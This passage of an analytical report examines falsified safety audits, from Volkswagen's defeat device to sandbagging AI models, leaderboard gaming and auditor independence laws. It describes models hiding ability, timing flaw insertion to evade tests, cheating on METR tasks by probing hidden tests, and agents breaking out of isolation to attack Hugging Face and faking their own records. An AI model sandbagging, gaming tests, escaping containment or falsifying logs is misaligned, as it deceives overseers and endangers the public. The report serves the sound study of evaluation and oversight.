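| Blue team with training and more time | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 0.20 |

The last row is based on the later analysis, which suggests that the blue team would have caught Oak and cleared Yew with more time. At the rates the blue team actually achieved, the certifier would do better to ignore the team and fail half of the safe-looking systems at random.

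Let *d* be the share of falsified models that a detector flags and *h* the share of honest ones. As long as falsification costs less than 1 − *d*, adding the detector multiplies the user's payoff under the best hidden-falsification test by

(1 − *h*) / (1 − *d*).

A detector helps only if it flags falsified models more often than honest ones. One that caught 90% of falsified models and flagged 10% of honest ones would multiply the certifier's payoff by nine. But when the rule deters all falsification, every flagged model is honest, and the certifier still has to reject it.

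False alarms do less harm under a rule that devalues grades. In the three-grade test, the middle grade is worth 0 to the user, so she loses nothing when it is rejected by mistake. But an honest developer loses half of its approvals to such mistakes, and the certifier has to give out more middle grades to keep honesty worthwhile.

Suppose falsification is free and the auditor always catches it, but also wrongly accuses a third of honest developers. These false accusations lower the user's payoff from 0.20 to 0.17 under the three-grade test, and from 0.30 to 0.20 under the rejection rule. Devaluation becomes the better rule once the auditor wrongly accuses more than half of honest developers.

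Missed cases are a bigger problem for the middle grade. At the blue team's second-phase rates, a developer that cheated would be less likely to lose its middle grade than an honest developer, so no middle grade, however large, could keep developers honest.

### Later experiments

Later studies have reused the game's models or tried similar methods on smaller ones. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked several models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Two ordinary Llama models, which nobody had prepared to sandbag, wrongly answered yes to three and six questions respectively. Three other ordinary models answered all 11 correctly. An auditor would need to know how a model family answers such questions before treating a confession as evidence.

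Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, tested whether detectors still work after models are retrained to evade them. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random sandbagging case above a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance. On a small model, an audit that read only text scored 0.978 at first and 0.560 after two rounds of retraining against it. The models still hid 40 to 49 points of accuracy. Probes also flagged 99% of the examples from harmlessly retrained models. A published detection rate is therefore a poor guide to the chance of detection in the theory, where the developer knows the test before acting.

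The evidence for recovering hidden ability is more encouraging. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, changed one internal quantity while a model was running, without retraining it. This restored the hidden ability in 28 of 33 runs on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, with a median recovery of 96%. It failed on models with a more thorough kind of lock, but a second method, which reused the model's stored response to the password, worked on those.

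An outside auditor might struggle to use the simpler method. Tan and colleagues calibrated it on 40 questions, using the model's internal activity both when it answered honestly and when it sandbagged. An auditor who can't yet get honest answers doesn't have such pairs. Training on a demonstration requires only one correct solution.

### Looking for sandbagging in the scores

Many auditors see only a model's answers. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for these auditors that uses only the sequence of scores. The paper simulates an agent that takes 50 tests, each scored from 0 for a harmless answer to 90 for an extremely dangerous one. The evaluator shuts the agent down if its total reaches a limit, and otherwise lets it act freely afterwards for a certain time.

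At its most dangerous, the agent averages 78.4 points per answer. The best sandbagging strategy is often to act dangerously for a while and then hold back as the total approaches the limit. An honestly incapable agent averages about 2.4 points per answer throughout. The statistical test divides the probability of the observed scores if the agent is honestly incapable by their probability if it is using the best sandbagging strategy. Sandbagging is the default conclusion, and the agent is cleared only if this ratio is high enough.

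Dyer and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of each kind of agent at each setting. With a limit of 500 points, the test separated the two kinds almost perfectly. With a limit of 100, which allows at most one extremely dangerous answer, the test became almost useless once the agent could expect 100 periods of freedom. A sandbagger under such a strict limit has to look incapable from the start.

Raising the bar deters hidden falsification, but here a stricter limit makes sandbagging harder to see in the scores. Dyer and colleagues suggest not letting the agent know how strict the limit is, but a certifier that publishes its rules can't easily keep this hidden.

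The test also requires the auditor to know how likely each score is under each strategy, and nobody has that information for a real language model. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) says the method has not yet been tested empirically.

A related method has at least been tested on real models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) flags a model if its pattern of results fits poorly with those of 171 genuine models, using a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the genuine ones. It caught 28 of 31 runs in which a model underperformed on selected questions, but only 11 of 31 in which it underperformed evenly across questions. A model that underperforms evenly looks much like one that is actually weak, which is also why Cedar went undetected.

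### When a model cannot tell a test from real use

The difficulty would largely disappear if a model behaved the same way in the test as in deployment. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* gives the example of a coding assistant that may secretly want to insert security flaws. Before testing, the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned. The evaluator runs 1,000 tests and, if it finds no flaw, deploys the assistant for 10,000 tasks.

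If a misaligned assistant inserted flaws 1% of the time whatever the circumstances, 1,000 clean tests would cut the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But a strategic assistant would choose its rate, *p*, to suit the test. If it can't tell tests from real tasks, it maximises the chance of passing times the number of flaws it can then insert:

(1 − *p*)^1,000 × 10,000*p*.

The assistant's best rate for inserting flaws is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, it has a 37% chance of passing, after which it inserts about 10 flaws. By Bayes' rule, if the assistant passes, the evaluator should still put the chance that it is misaligned at 27%. More testing would reduce the number of flaws but not the assistant's chance of passing. With 2,000 tests, it would halve its rate and still pass 37% of the time, but it would insert only about five flaws.

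This protection can fail if a few real tasks contain an unmistakable sign that they are real and no test does. On the same assumptions, once more than about one real task in 1,000 has such a sign, the assistant's best strategy is to behave perfectly until it sees one. It then always passes, however many tests the evaluator adds. If the signs appear only in tests, the assistant may misbehave when it sees none, and the evaluator can still catch it.

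Even a perfectly realistic test misses harm that the evaluator can't recognise. A strategic model would cause that kind of harm rather than behave well, since doing so carries no risk of detection.

### What outputs alone cannot establish

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, turns this problem into a lower bound on an auditor's error. An unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one except on certain trigger inputs. These make up at most a share *ε* of test inputs but at least a share *δ* of inputs in real use, and *L* is the extra harm that the model does on them, on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor who draws *m* independent test inputs and sees only the outputs must estimate the harm in deployment. For at least one of the two models, the auditor's expected error is at least

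(*δL*/4) × (1 − *ε*)^*m*.

Suppose triggers make up one in 1,000 test inputs but half of real use, and the harm is as large as possible. The error is at least 0.11 after 100 queries and at least 0.05 after 1,000. The auditor needs about 3,000 queries for a 95% chance of hitting at least one trigger.

The result assumes that outputs outside the triggers give no hint of the problem, and it covers only an auditor who samples at random. For an auditor who chooses each question based on earlier answers, Srivastava proves a much weaker bound, (*εL*/4) × (1 − *mε*), which is tiny when triggers are rare. Another theorem uses cryptography to restore the large gap. If triggers depend on a secret key that the auditor lacks, every real input can be a trigger, and no auditor with realistic computing power can tell the safe model from the unsafe one. The proof fails if the auditor can generate valid triggers.

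Access to a model's internals avoids these bounds only if the auditor can read those internals accurately. Let *γ* be the share of triggers that a probe flags minus the share of harmless inputs it flags. Srivastava shows that a number of samples proportional to 1/*γ*² is enough. If a probe flagged 99% of harmless inputs, as in the experiments by Soopal and colleagues, *γ* could be at most 0.01, and the formula would give at least 10,000 times as many samples as for a perfect probe.

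Training also avoids the bounds. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) points out that fine-tuning and added noise change the model, so they can expose what no behavioural test of the unchanged model can. This is consistent with the auditing game, in which training on a single correct demonstration revealed more about Cedar than 160 hours of work without training.

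## Observed cases of tests passed by falsification

Researchers in the experiments arranged the deception themselves, so they knew about it from the start. In real cases, someone has to discover the deception and show that it was deliberate. Investigators did both at Volkswagen, the case that opens Perez-Richet and Skreta's slides.

### Volkswagen's test mode

A carmaker can sell a car in the United States only if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has issued a certificate of conformity for it (California Air Resources Board, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*). This certificate corresponds to the approval in the theory. In 2006, Volkswagen's engineers began to design a diesel engine for new, stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realised they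 could not build an engine that both met the limits and appealed to enough Americans, so they decided to cheat the test.

In the official emissions test, a car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the sequence and ran the emission controls in full. On the road, it reduced them, and cars with the 2.0-litre engine emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxide limit. Cars with the 3.0-litre engine emitted up to nine times the limit, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars with this software in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

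In March 2014, a research centre at West Virginia University published measurements, commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, showing that some Volkswagens polluted far more on the road than in the official test. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen employees offered regulators innocent technical explanations, while the regulators asked increasingly specific questions and tested the cars themselves. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the company admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators demanded an explanation.

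The road measurements served the same purpose as check questions in an AI audit. Volkswagen made excuses for 18 months after failing the comparison, which shows how long a developer can put off the consequences. An AI company could likewise blame a failed comparison on a recent update.

### What the deception cost

The cheating software took engineering work to build, and around 2012 parts began to fail in some cars. The engineers attributed the failures to the strain of running in test mode. In 2014, they changed the software so that cars started in road mode and used the angle of the steering wheel to help recognise a test. They told regulators and customers that the update would improve durability and emissions.

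Being caught cost Volkswagen far more, with penalties and settlements totaling $20 billion in the United States alone, or about $34,000 per car. In January 2017, the company agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, on top of settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion in 2016.

In the theory, the cost of falsification is what the developer expects to pay when it decides whether to falsify, which may be far from what it ends up paying. Suppose Volkswagen earned $3,000 per car (an invented figure) and foresaw the whole bill. Cheating would then have seemed profitable only if the company thought the chance of exposure was below about 9%. So either exposure seemed very unlikely or nobody imagined a bill of that size. A certifier can't infer the cost of falsification from past settlements alone, because it also depends on how likely developers think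 exposure is.

### Where the theory fits Volkswagen

Much of the Volkswagen case fits the theory well. Volkswagen wanted certificates regardless of what its cars emitted, knew the test in detail and left the cars as dirty as before. It also rejected an honest option, a cleaner engine that fewer people would buy. The theory predicts this choice when a repair costs more than falsification. The software also had the economies of scale that the best test under hidden falsification relies on, since hiding emissions of 40 times the limit probably cost little more than hiding nine times.

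The theory's assumption that the user correctly guesses how much cheating goes on fits these cases worst. The EPA did not announce that it would screen for defeat devices until 25 September 2015, a week after it formally accused Volkswagen, which suggests that it had not routinely screened for them before. A trusting user can do much worse than the theory predicts. In the running example, at a falsification cost of 0.5, developers would falsify the test result of every unsafe system and she would approve all of these systems, for a payoff of −0.40 per system instead of the 0 that a suspicious user gets.

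The theory also assumes that the developer decides only once whether to cheat. Volkswagen could reconsider with each model year, but stopping would not have removed its liability for the cars already on the road. A company that has already cheated therefore has more reason to continue than a company with no such liability has to start, so leniency for an early confession might achieve more than a larger fine.

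Volkswagen may not have been the only carmaker that expected to get away with cheating on emissions tests. Perez-Richet and Skreta note that the day after Volkswagen's plea agreement, the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of using illegal software that let thousands of vehicles exceed emissions limits.

### Teachers who changed their pupils' answers

Volkswagen falsified what the test measured, but a result can also be altered afterwards, as when a teacher corrects her pupils' answer sheets after an exam. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, used statistical analysis to find such cases in Chicago's public schools. Teachers had strong reasons to cheat by then. California offered merit pay of up to $25,000 to teachers at schools whose scores rose sharply, and in some states the staff of persistently failing schools had to reapply for their jobs (NBER, *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*).

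Jacob and Levitt combined two signs of cheating. One was an unexpected swing in a classroom's scores, such as a large gain that disappears the following year. The other was a suspicious pattern in the answers, such as the same run of correct answers on many pupils' sheets. Either sign can have an innocent explanation, since a good teacher also raises scores and pupils who learned the same lesson may make the same mistakes, but an innocent explanation is less likely when both signs appear. Scores in the flagged classrooms fell on a closely monitored retest.

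By one estimate, serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5% of elementary school classrooms each year. The share can be much higher among classrooms that win bonuses. If bonuses go to the tenth of classrooms with the largest gains, and cheating always gets a classroom into that group, then at least 40 to 50% of the bonuses go to classrooms where cheating occurred.

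Jacob and Levitt also found that fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected how often teachers cheated. In the simplest version of the theory, all developers are equally reluctant to falsify results, so a slightly larger reward either changes nothing or leads all of them to do it. A gradual response suggests that teachers differ in how much they mind cheating or fear discovery. If AI companies differ in the same way, a certifier can expect a somewhat larger fine to deter some of them, if not all.

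They warn especially about "bright line" rules, under which a small difference in scores has large consequences. In the best honest test under hidden falsification, the chance of passing instead rises gradually with measured safety.

Unlike the Volkswagen case, an estimate like theirs includes cheats whom nobody had caught. But it requires a large number of classrooms taking the same test. A handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and each releases only a few a year, so nobody can estimate how common falsified AI audits are this way.

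### The model that Meta sent to a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, ranks chatbots by popular vote. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. In April 2025, a version of Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users soon noticed the model Meta had released lacked the ranked model's expressive, emoji-filled style. The released model was a different one, and it did worse than several older rivals.

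Like Volkswagen, Meta gave the examiner one product and customers another, but Meta disclosed this, though not prominently. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, it labelled the ranked model "experimental" and stated in fine print that it had "optimized" this version "for conversationality". In a statement reproduced on Willison's blog (2025), LMArena complained that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and promised to change the policy. That was a mild sanction compared with Volkswagen's $34,000 per car. If public embarrassment is the main penalty, the theory predicts a lot of gaming.

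Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder reported that he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He was leaving to found his own company and had little reason to protect Meta. Still, an insider's account is better evidence of intent than the scores.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a less visible way to climb the same ranking. Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. The paper identifies 27 private versions from Meta in the month before Llama 4 was released, and ten from Google over three months.

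To measure the advantage of picking the best of many scores, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The identical copies' scores each had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the best of 27 such copies would on average beat its true level by about 20 points by luck. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but picking the best of many noisy scores inflates a ranking regardless of who reports it.

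All the private scores were genuine and the organisers allowed the practice, so it is hard to call this falsification. It is more like taking unlimited resits and reporting one grade. The best test under hidden falsification has to rule out such resits.

Private testing also gives developers data they can train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a closely related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gains on other tasks were limited, as is typical of narrow training.

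### Coding tests that models had already seen

A model can also learn the test questions without anyone deciding that it should. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems from public software projects that a model must fix without seeing the tests that judge its solutions. OpenAI, which helped create the set, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem in some cases. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do so for one problem given only the problem's ID.

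Faulty problems helped reveal the leak. OpenAI audited 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. For example, one test required a function name that the problem never mentioned, so a correct solution could fail. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled public release notes that mentioned a feature the hidden test required but the problem didn't mention.

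A certifier could deliberately add a few questions whose expected answers contain an arbitrary detail that nobody could work out. A model that gets them right has probably seen the answers, but that doesn't show whether the developer meant it to see them.

The theory assumes that a developer must spend resources to falsify a test result. When test questions leak into training data, the developer must instead spend resources to keep the result honest, because the questions come from public code that many companies use for training and have to be filtered out. A penalty for failing to filter them might help, but a fine for deliberate cheating would not.

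OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in how people judge coding benchmarks. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that itself runs the benchmark, also labels it "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, then withdrew the recommendation because of faulty tasks rather than leaked answers. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review flagged 27.4%, and a review by software engineers flagged 34.1%. OpenAI had earlier found some signs of leaked answers, but they were rarer and weaker than for SWE-bench Verified.

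The faults still make a high score hard to interpret. In eight months, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of tasks are broken and a model passes 80%, the broken tasks it passes must make up at least 10% of the total. Some of those tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes. The model might pass others by guessing well or remembering the answers, and auditors can't distinguish these cases from the pass rate alone.

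### One model with three scores

In June 2026, the independent evaluator METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

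The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with those attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

A simpler example shows why the three methods disagree. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% (40 of 70) if the evaluator discards the tasks where it cheated. The first figure assumes that without cheating the model would have failed all 30 of those tasks, the second that it would have solved them all, and the third that it would have solved them at the same rate as the other 70. The third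 assumption is doubtful if models cheat mostly on hard tasks. Discarding tasks where models cheated also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long ones.

METR knew how much cheating it had detected, but unlike the user in the theory of detected falsification, it couldn't work out how much to discount the grade. The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. To discount a grade correctly, the user also needs to know what an honest attempt would have produced.

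Counting cheating as failure is strict in a test of skill, but it makes a cheating model look safer in a dangerous-capability test, where a low score is a pass. A cautious certifier would fix the tasks and rerun them, or at least report the higher scores alongside the lowest one.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research tasks. It based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the outside evaluation relied in part on evidence from the model's developer.

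METR doesn't suggest that OpenAI arranged the cheating. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning and told it about model misbehaviour seen inside the company. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such open misbehaviour, and said it might worry more if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to evade detection. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean either that models cheat less or that they hide it better.

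### Intent, and the cases that nobody finds

In none of these AI cases did a developer deliberately falsify a third-party safety audit. Chatbot Arena measures popularity, SWE-bench measures coding skill, and in METR's evaluation the model cheated, not the developer. Meta's special version comes closest, but Meta had labelled it.

Intent is the hardest part of falsification to establish. Road measurements of Volkswagen's cars showed only that emissions were higher than in laboratory tests. Proof that the company meant to deceive came from a criminal investigation and from its guilty plea in March 2017, which a federal court accepted, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. An auditor working under contract has no powers comparable to those of a criminal investigator.

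Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, call it "hard, if not impossible" to prove widespread intentional misconduct in AI benchmarking. They point to Llama 4 and to FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, as warning signals. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build FrontierMath, and the two kept their partnership secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model with a striking score on it. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train the model on the problems. Branford and Kraft don't show that OpenAI broke the promise, and outsiders have little means of finding out under such an arrangement.

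A lack of publicly known cases would also be weak evidence that developers don't falsify AI audits. Volkswagen began selling its rigged cars in 2008 and admitted it seven years later, in 2015. If a falsified AI audit has a similar chance of exposure, about one in seven each year, and developers falsified five audits two years ago, there is a 21% chance that none of the five would have come to light by now. The chance of exposure may well be lower for AI, because anyone could buy a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust on the road, whereas a developer can delete a special version of a model built for an auditor as soon as the audit ends.

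## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

The theory assumes that the certifier serves the user and keeps to the announced test. When tests are repeated, however, she has reasons to depart from what she announced. She also may not serve the user, because the audited company often chooses and pays its auditor, and an auditor that hopes for more work from a client has a reason to please it.

A lenient auditor does the same damage as falsification. Suppose two of ten audit firms will pass any AI system, and the other eight use an accurate test that developers cannot falsify. If a regulator assigns auditors at random, a fifth of the 70 unsafe systems in the running example go to the lenient firms, so 14 of them pass along with the 30 safe ones. The user approves all 44 and gets 0.16 per system. If developers choose their own auditors, every developer with an unsafe system hires a lenient firm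 and all 100 systems pass. A user who can't tell the firms apart learns nothing from a pass and gets 0. As long as users trusted a pass, the two lenient firms would win at least 70 of the 100 contracts, and the strict firms would be tempted to relax their standards.

Reputation could solve this if buyers knew which two firms were lenient. They would ignore those firms' certificates, and developers with safe systems would hire a strict firm. But buyers can learn which firms are lenient only from audits that later turn out to be wrong, and AI auditing is too new to have much of a record.

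### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' loyalty comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Industrial plants there had to undergo environmental audits by private firms. Under the old arrangement, each plant chose its auditor and paid it directly.

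For the plants in the treatment group, the 2012 draft by Duflo and colleagues describes three changes:

- The experiment assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool of money paid the auditors.
- Other inspectors checked a random selection of the auditors' reports, which the draft calls back-checking.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. The changes made auditors more truthful and greatly reduced the share of plants that they falsely reported as compliant. A Harvard Business School summary puts the difference in such false reports at 80%. The plants responded by cutting their pollution.

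That response fits the earlier calculation about repairs, because a plant gains from cleaning up only if clean and dirty plants get different reports. The trial is evidence that reforming auditors can improve the thing being audited, even without changes to the legal limit or the measuring equipment.

An auditor who invents a reading has no reason to make it better than the plant needs to pass, so false readings cluster just within the limit. A regulator with many AI audits could look for the same pattern, such as an unusual number of chatbots that pass with exactly one dangerous answer when the certifier allows one. This check would need far more audits than there are frontier models.

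### Why the credit cannot be divided

Every treated plant got all three changes at once, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Their separate effects might not sum to the combined effect, because each change affects how well the others work.

Suppose an auditor expects $100,000 in future business from a client if it hides a violation, and back-checks catch one false report in ten. The auditor stays honest only if getting caught costs it at least $1 million. Random assignment removes most of the future business, because the client no longer decides whom to hire. If the only remaining gain from lying is a $10,000 bribe, a $100,000 loss is enough to keep the auditor honest. Back-checks might therefore work only when combined with random assignment. To separate the effects, researchers would need eight groups of plants, one for each combination of the three changes, including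 none.

Some of these changes would be much easier to copy in AI auditing than others. A central pool only requires developers to pay a levy to a regulator, which then pays the auditors. Random assignment is harder because it works best with many interchangeable auditors, and few organisations can test the most advanced models. Those organisations also have different specialities, so a regulator might have only two to choose from.

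A back-check has to test the same system as the original audit. An inspector can return to a factory and sample the same chimney, but an AI developer may have replaced the model by the time the second team arrives. The developer would have to preserve the audited version, including any filters and system prompts around it. Saving only the model's weights would miss a filter that recognised the first auditor's account. A back-check also wouldn't expose falsification that fooled both teams. It deters cheating by the auditor, so the certifier still needs check questions or similar methods to deter cheating by the developer.

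Still, the evidence from Gujarat does not support the idea that professional standards alone will keep auditors honest when clients hire and pay them. Most of the AI rules of 2026 leave developers to hire and pay their own auditors.

### The rules in October 2026

| Rule | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Auditor's access | Link to the deployed system | If the developer falsifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
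| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | The developer | Materials necessary for the audit | Depends on the developer's own safety protocols | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million, if it counts as a violation |
| California SB 813, voluntary | The developer, but pay can't depend on the result | Whatever the developer agrees to | Verifiers must be able to assess systems in operation | No penalty in the act |
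| California AB 1405, from 2029 | The company under audit | The auditor must report gaps in its access | None | No penalty for the company |
| FRONTIER Act, a federal bill | The developer, from licensed verifiers if it is very large | Verifiers propose their methods when they apply for a licence | New transparency report after a substantial modification | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The Commission can demand access | The Commission can examine models on the market | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for misleading information |

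Illinois was the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* reports that the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The audits begin in January 2028, a year after the act takes effect. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that the developer hires the auditor and that only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act.

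According to the law firm Akerman, the auditor in Illinois checks whether the developer follows its own published safety protocols. A developer can therefore pass honestly by writing undemanding protocols. In the theory, the certifier sets the operational standard, often above what the user needs. Because the developer writes much of the standard in Illinois, it may have less need to falsify anything. The public has to judge the result from a redacted report, and DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full one.

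The fines are small for companies of this size. Suppose a clean audit is worth $100 million to a developer, and a developer that deceives the auditor has a one-in-two chance of being caught. If deception counts as a first violation, the expected fine is at most $500,000, or 0.005 of the value of approval. If falsification had no other cost, the user in the running example would get 0.0015 per system from the best test under hidden falsification. Any real deterrence would have to come from lost customers, lawsuits and embarrassment.

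California passed two laws that regulate auditors but do not themselves require audits, which are left to developers unless another law requires them. The governor approved one of the two, SB 813, on 9 September 2026, and it became Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, according to the legislative record. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, also confirmed the signing, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. However, AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* states that the bill failed this session.

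The protection that AI Frontiers discusses did not become law, however. Under an earlier version of the bill, a developer would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its system, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. This makes a certificate less valuable to a developer, who therefore has less to gain from falsification.

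SB 813 requires a state agency to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations" by January 2028. A developer may pay such an organisation at market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The auditor still has an incentive to please the developer, which may hire it again. Random assignment removes that incentive. The agency can end an organisation's designation for misrepresentations in its audit reports, but the law has no penalty for a developer that deceives an honest auditor.

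The companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors can't review their own work and must keep their evidence for ten years. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars an individual from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the client can apply the day after the audit ends.

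AB 1405 requires the auditor to describe any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access it had. This could help users more than the law's rules on conflicts of interest. A developer can still refuse access, but the auditor must report any material gap that results. The auditor must give this report to the company, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

### What the federal bill would add

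The FRONTIER Act, which six House members from both parties sponsor, goes further. It would require every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check its compliance with its own safety framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an assessment by a licensed verifier. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill, introduced in July, as still in committee.

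The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines adequate safety in almost the same way as the theory. Its baseline standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The verifier would judge whether the developer's framework and practices meet this standard, so a very large developer could no longer pass just by following weak rules it wrote itself.

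The bill also gives verifiers a reason to be accurate. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be adequately safe. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. This works like a back-check, but relies on later events to reveal mistakes. That is a weakness because the bill is about disasters that injure or kill more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. A verifier that approves a model with a 2% chance of causing such a disaster each year will probably stay in business for decades unless someone finds the flaw another way. The exception for ignored recommendations also encourages verifiers to protect their licences by listing every conceivable problem in their reports.

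A daily fine deters long-running deception much better than a single fine. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day. In the $100 million example, suppose the developer's deception counts as one continuing violation and lasts 200 days before anyone exposes it. The maximum fine is then $200 million. With a one-in-two chance of exposure, the expected fine is $100 million, which equals the full value of approval, and the accurate test becomes usable again. However, courts could impose much less than the maximum.

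According to BillTrack50, the bill would override state laws that impose new auditing duties on AI developers. If Congress passes it, Illinois may never hold its first audit. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Public inspectors and private pledges

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, instead of relying on an auditor the developer picked. It can also demand access to the model. A company that refuses, or gives the Commission misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers are for investigations, and the Act leaves most routine testing of the riskiest general-purpose models to their developers.

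In the United States, the September White House accord relies on companies' promises to work with outside auditors. OpenAI's agreements with four outside evaluators may give them more access than any American law guarantees, for example to unfinished models. Evaluators who work inside a company can compare the version they test with the version customers get, but only for as long as the company lets them. A pledge also sets no fine for deceiving them.

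A recent investigation illustrates such access. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. According to Depp's *Certified Uncertain*, they had six days on site and about 1,300 long transcripts, but no direct access to some of the relevant infrastructure or to the main model involved. Parts of the record were missing. In about 7% of the transcripts, the investigators found that agents had successfully faked records of their own actions.

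The investigators had to rely on other AI agents to read so much material. OpenAI donated the computing credits for the work, worth about $400,000. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the investigators used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Nothing suggests that the gift influenced the findings, which were uncomfortable for OpenAI. But an auditor that needs its client's computers and model depends on the client even if it accepts no fee. A central pool for AI audits would have to cover computing as well as salaries.

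### The case for levels of assurance

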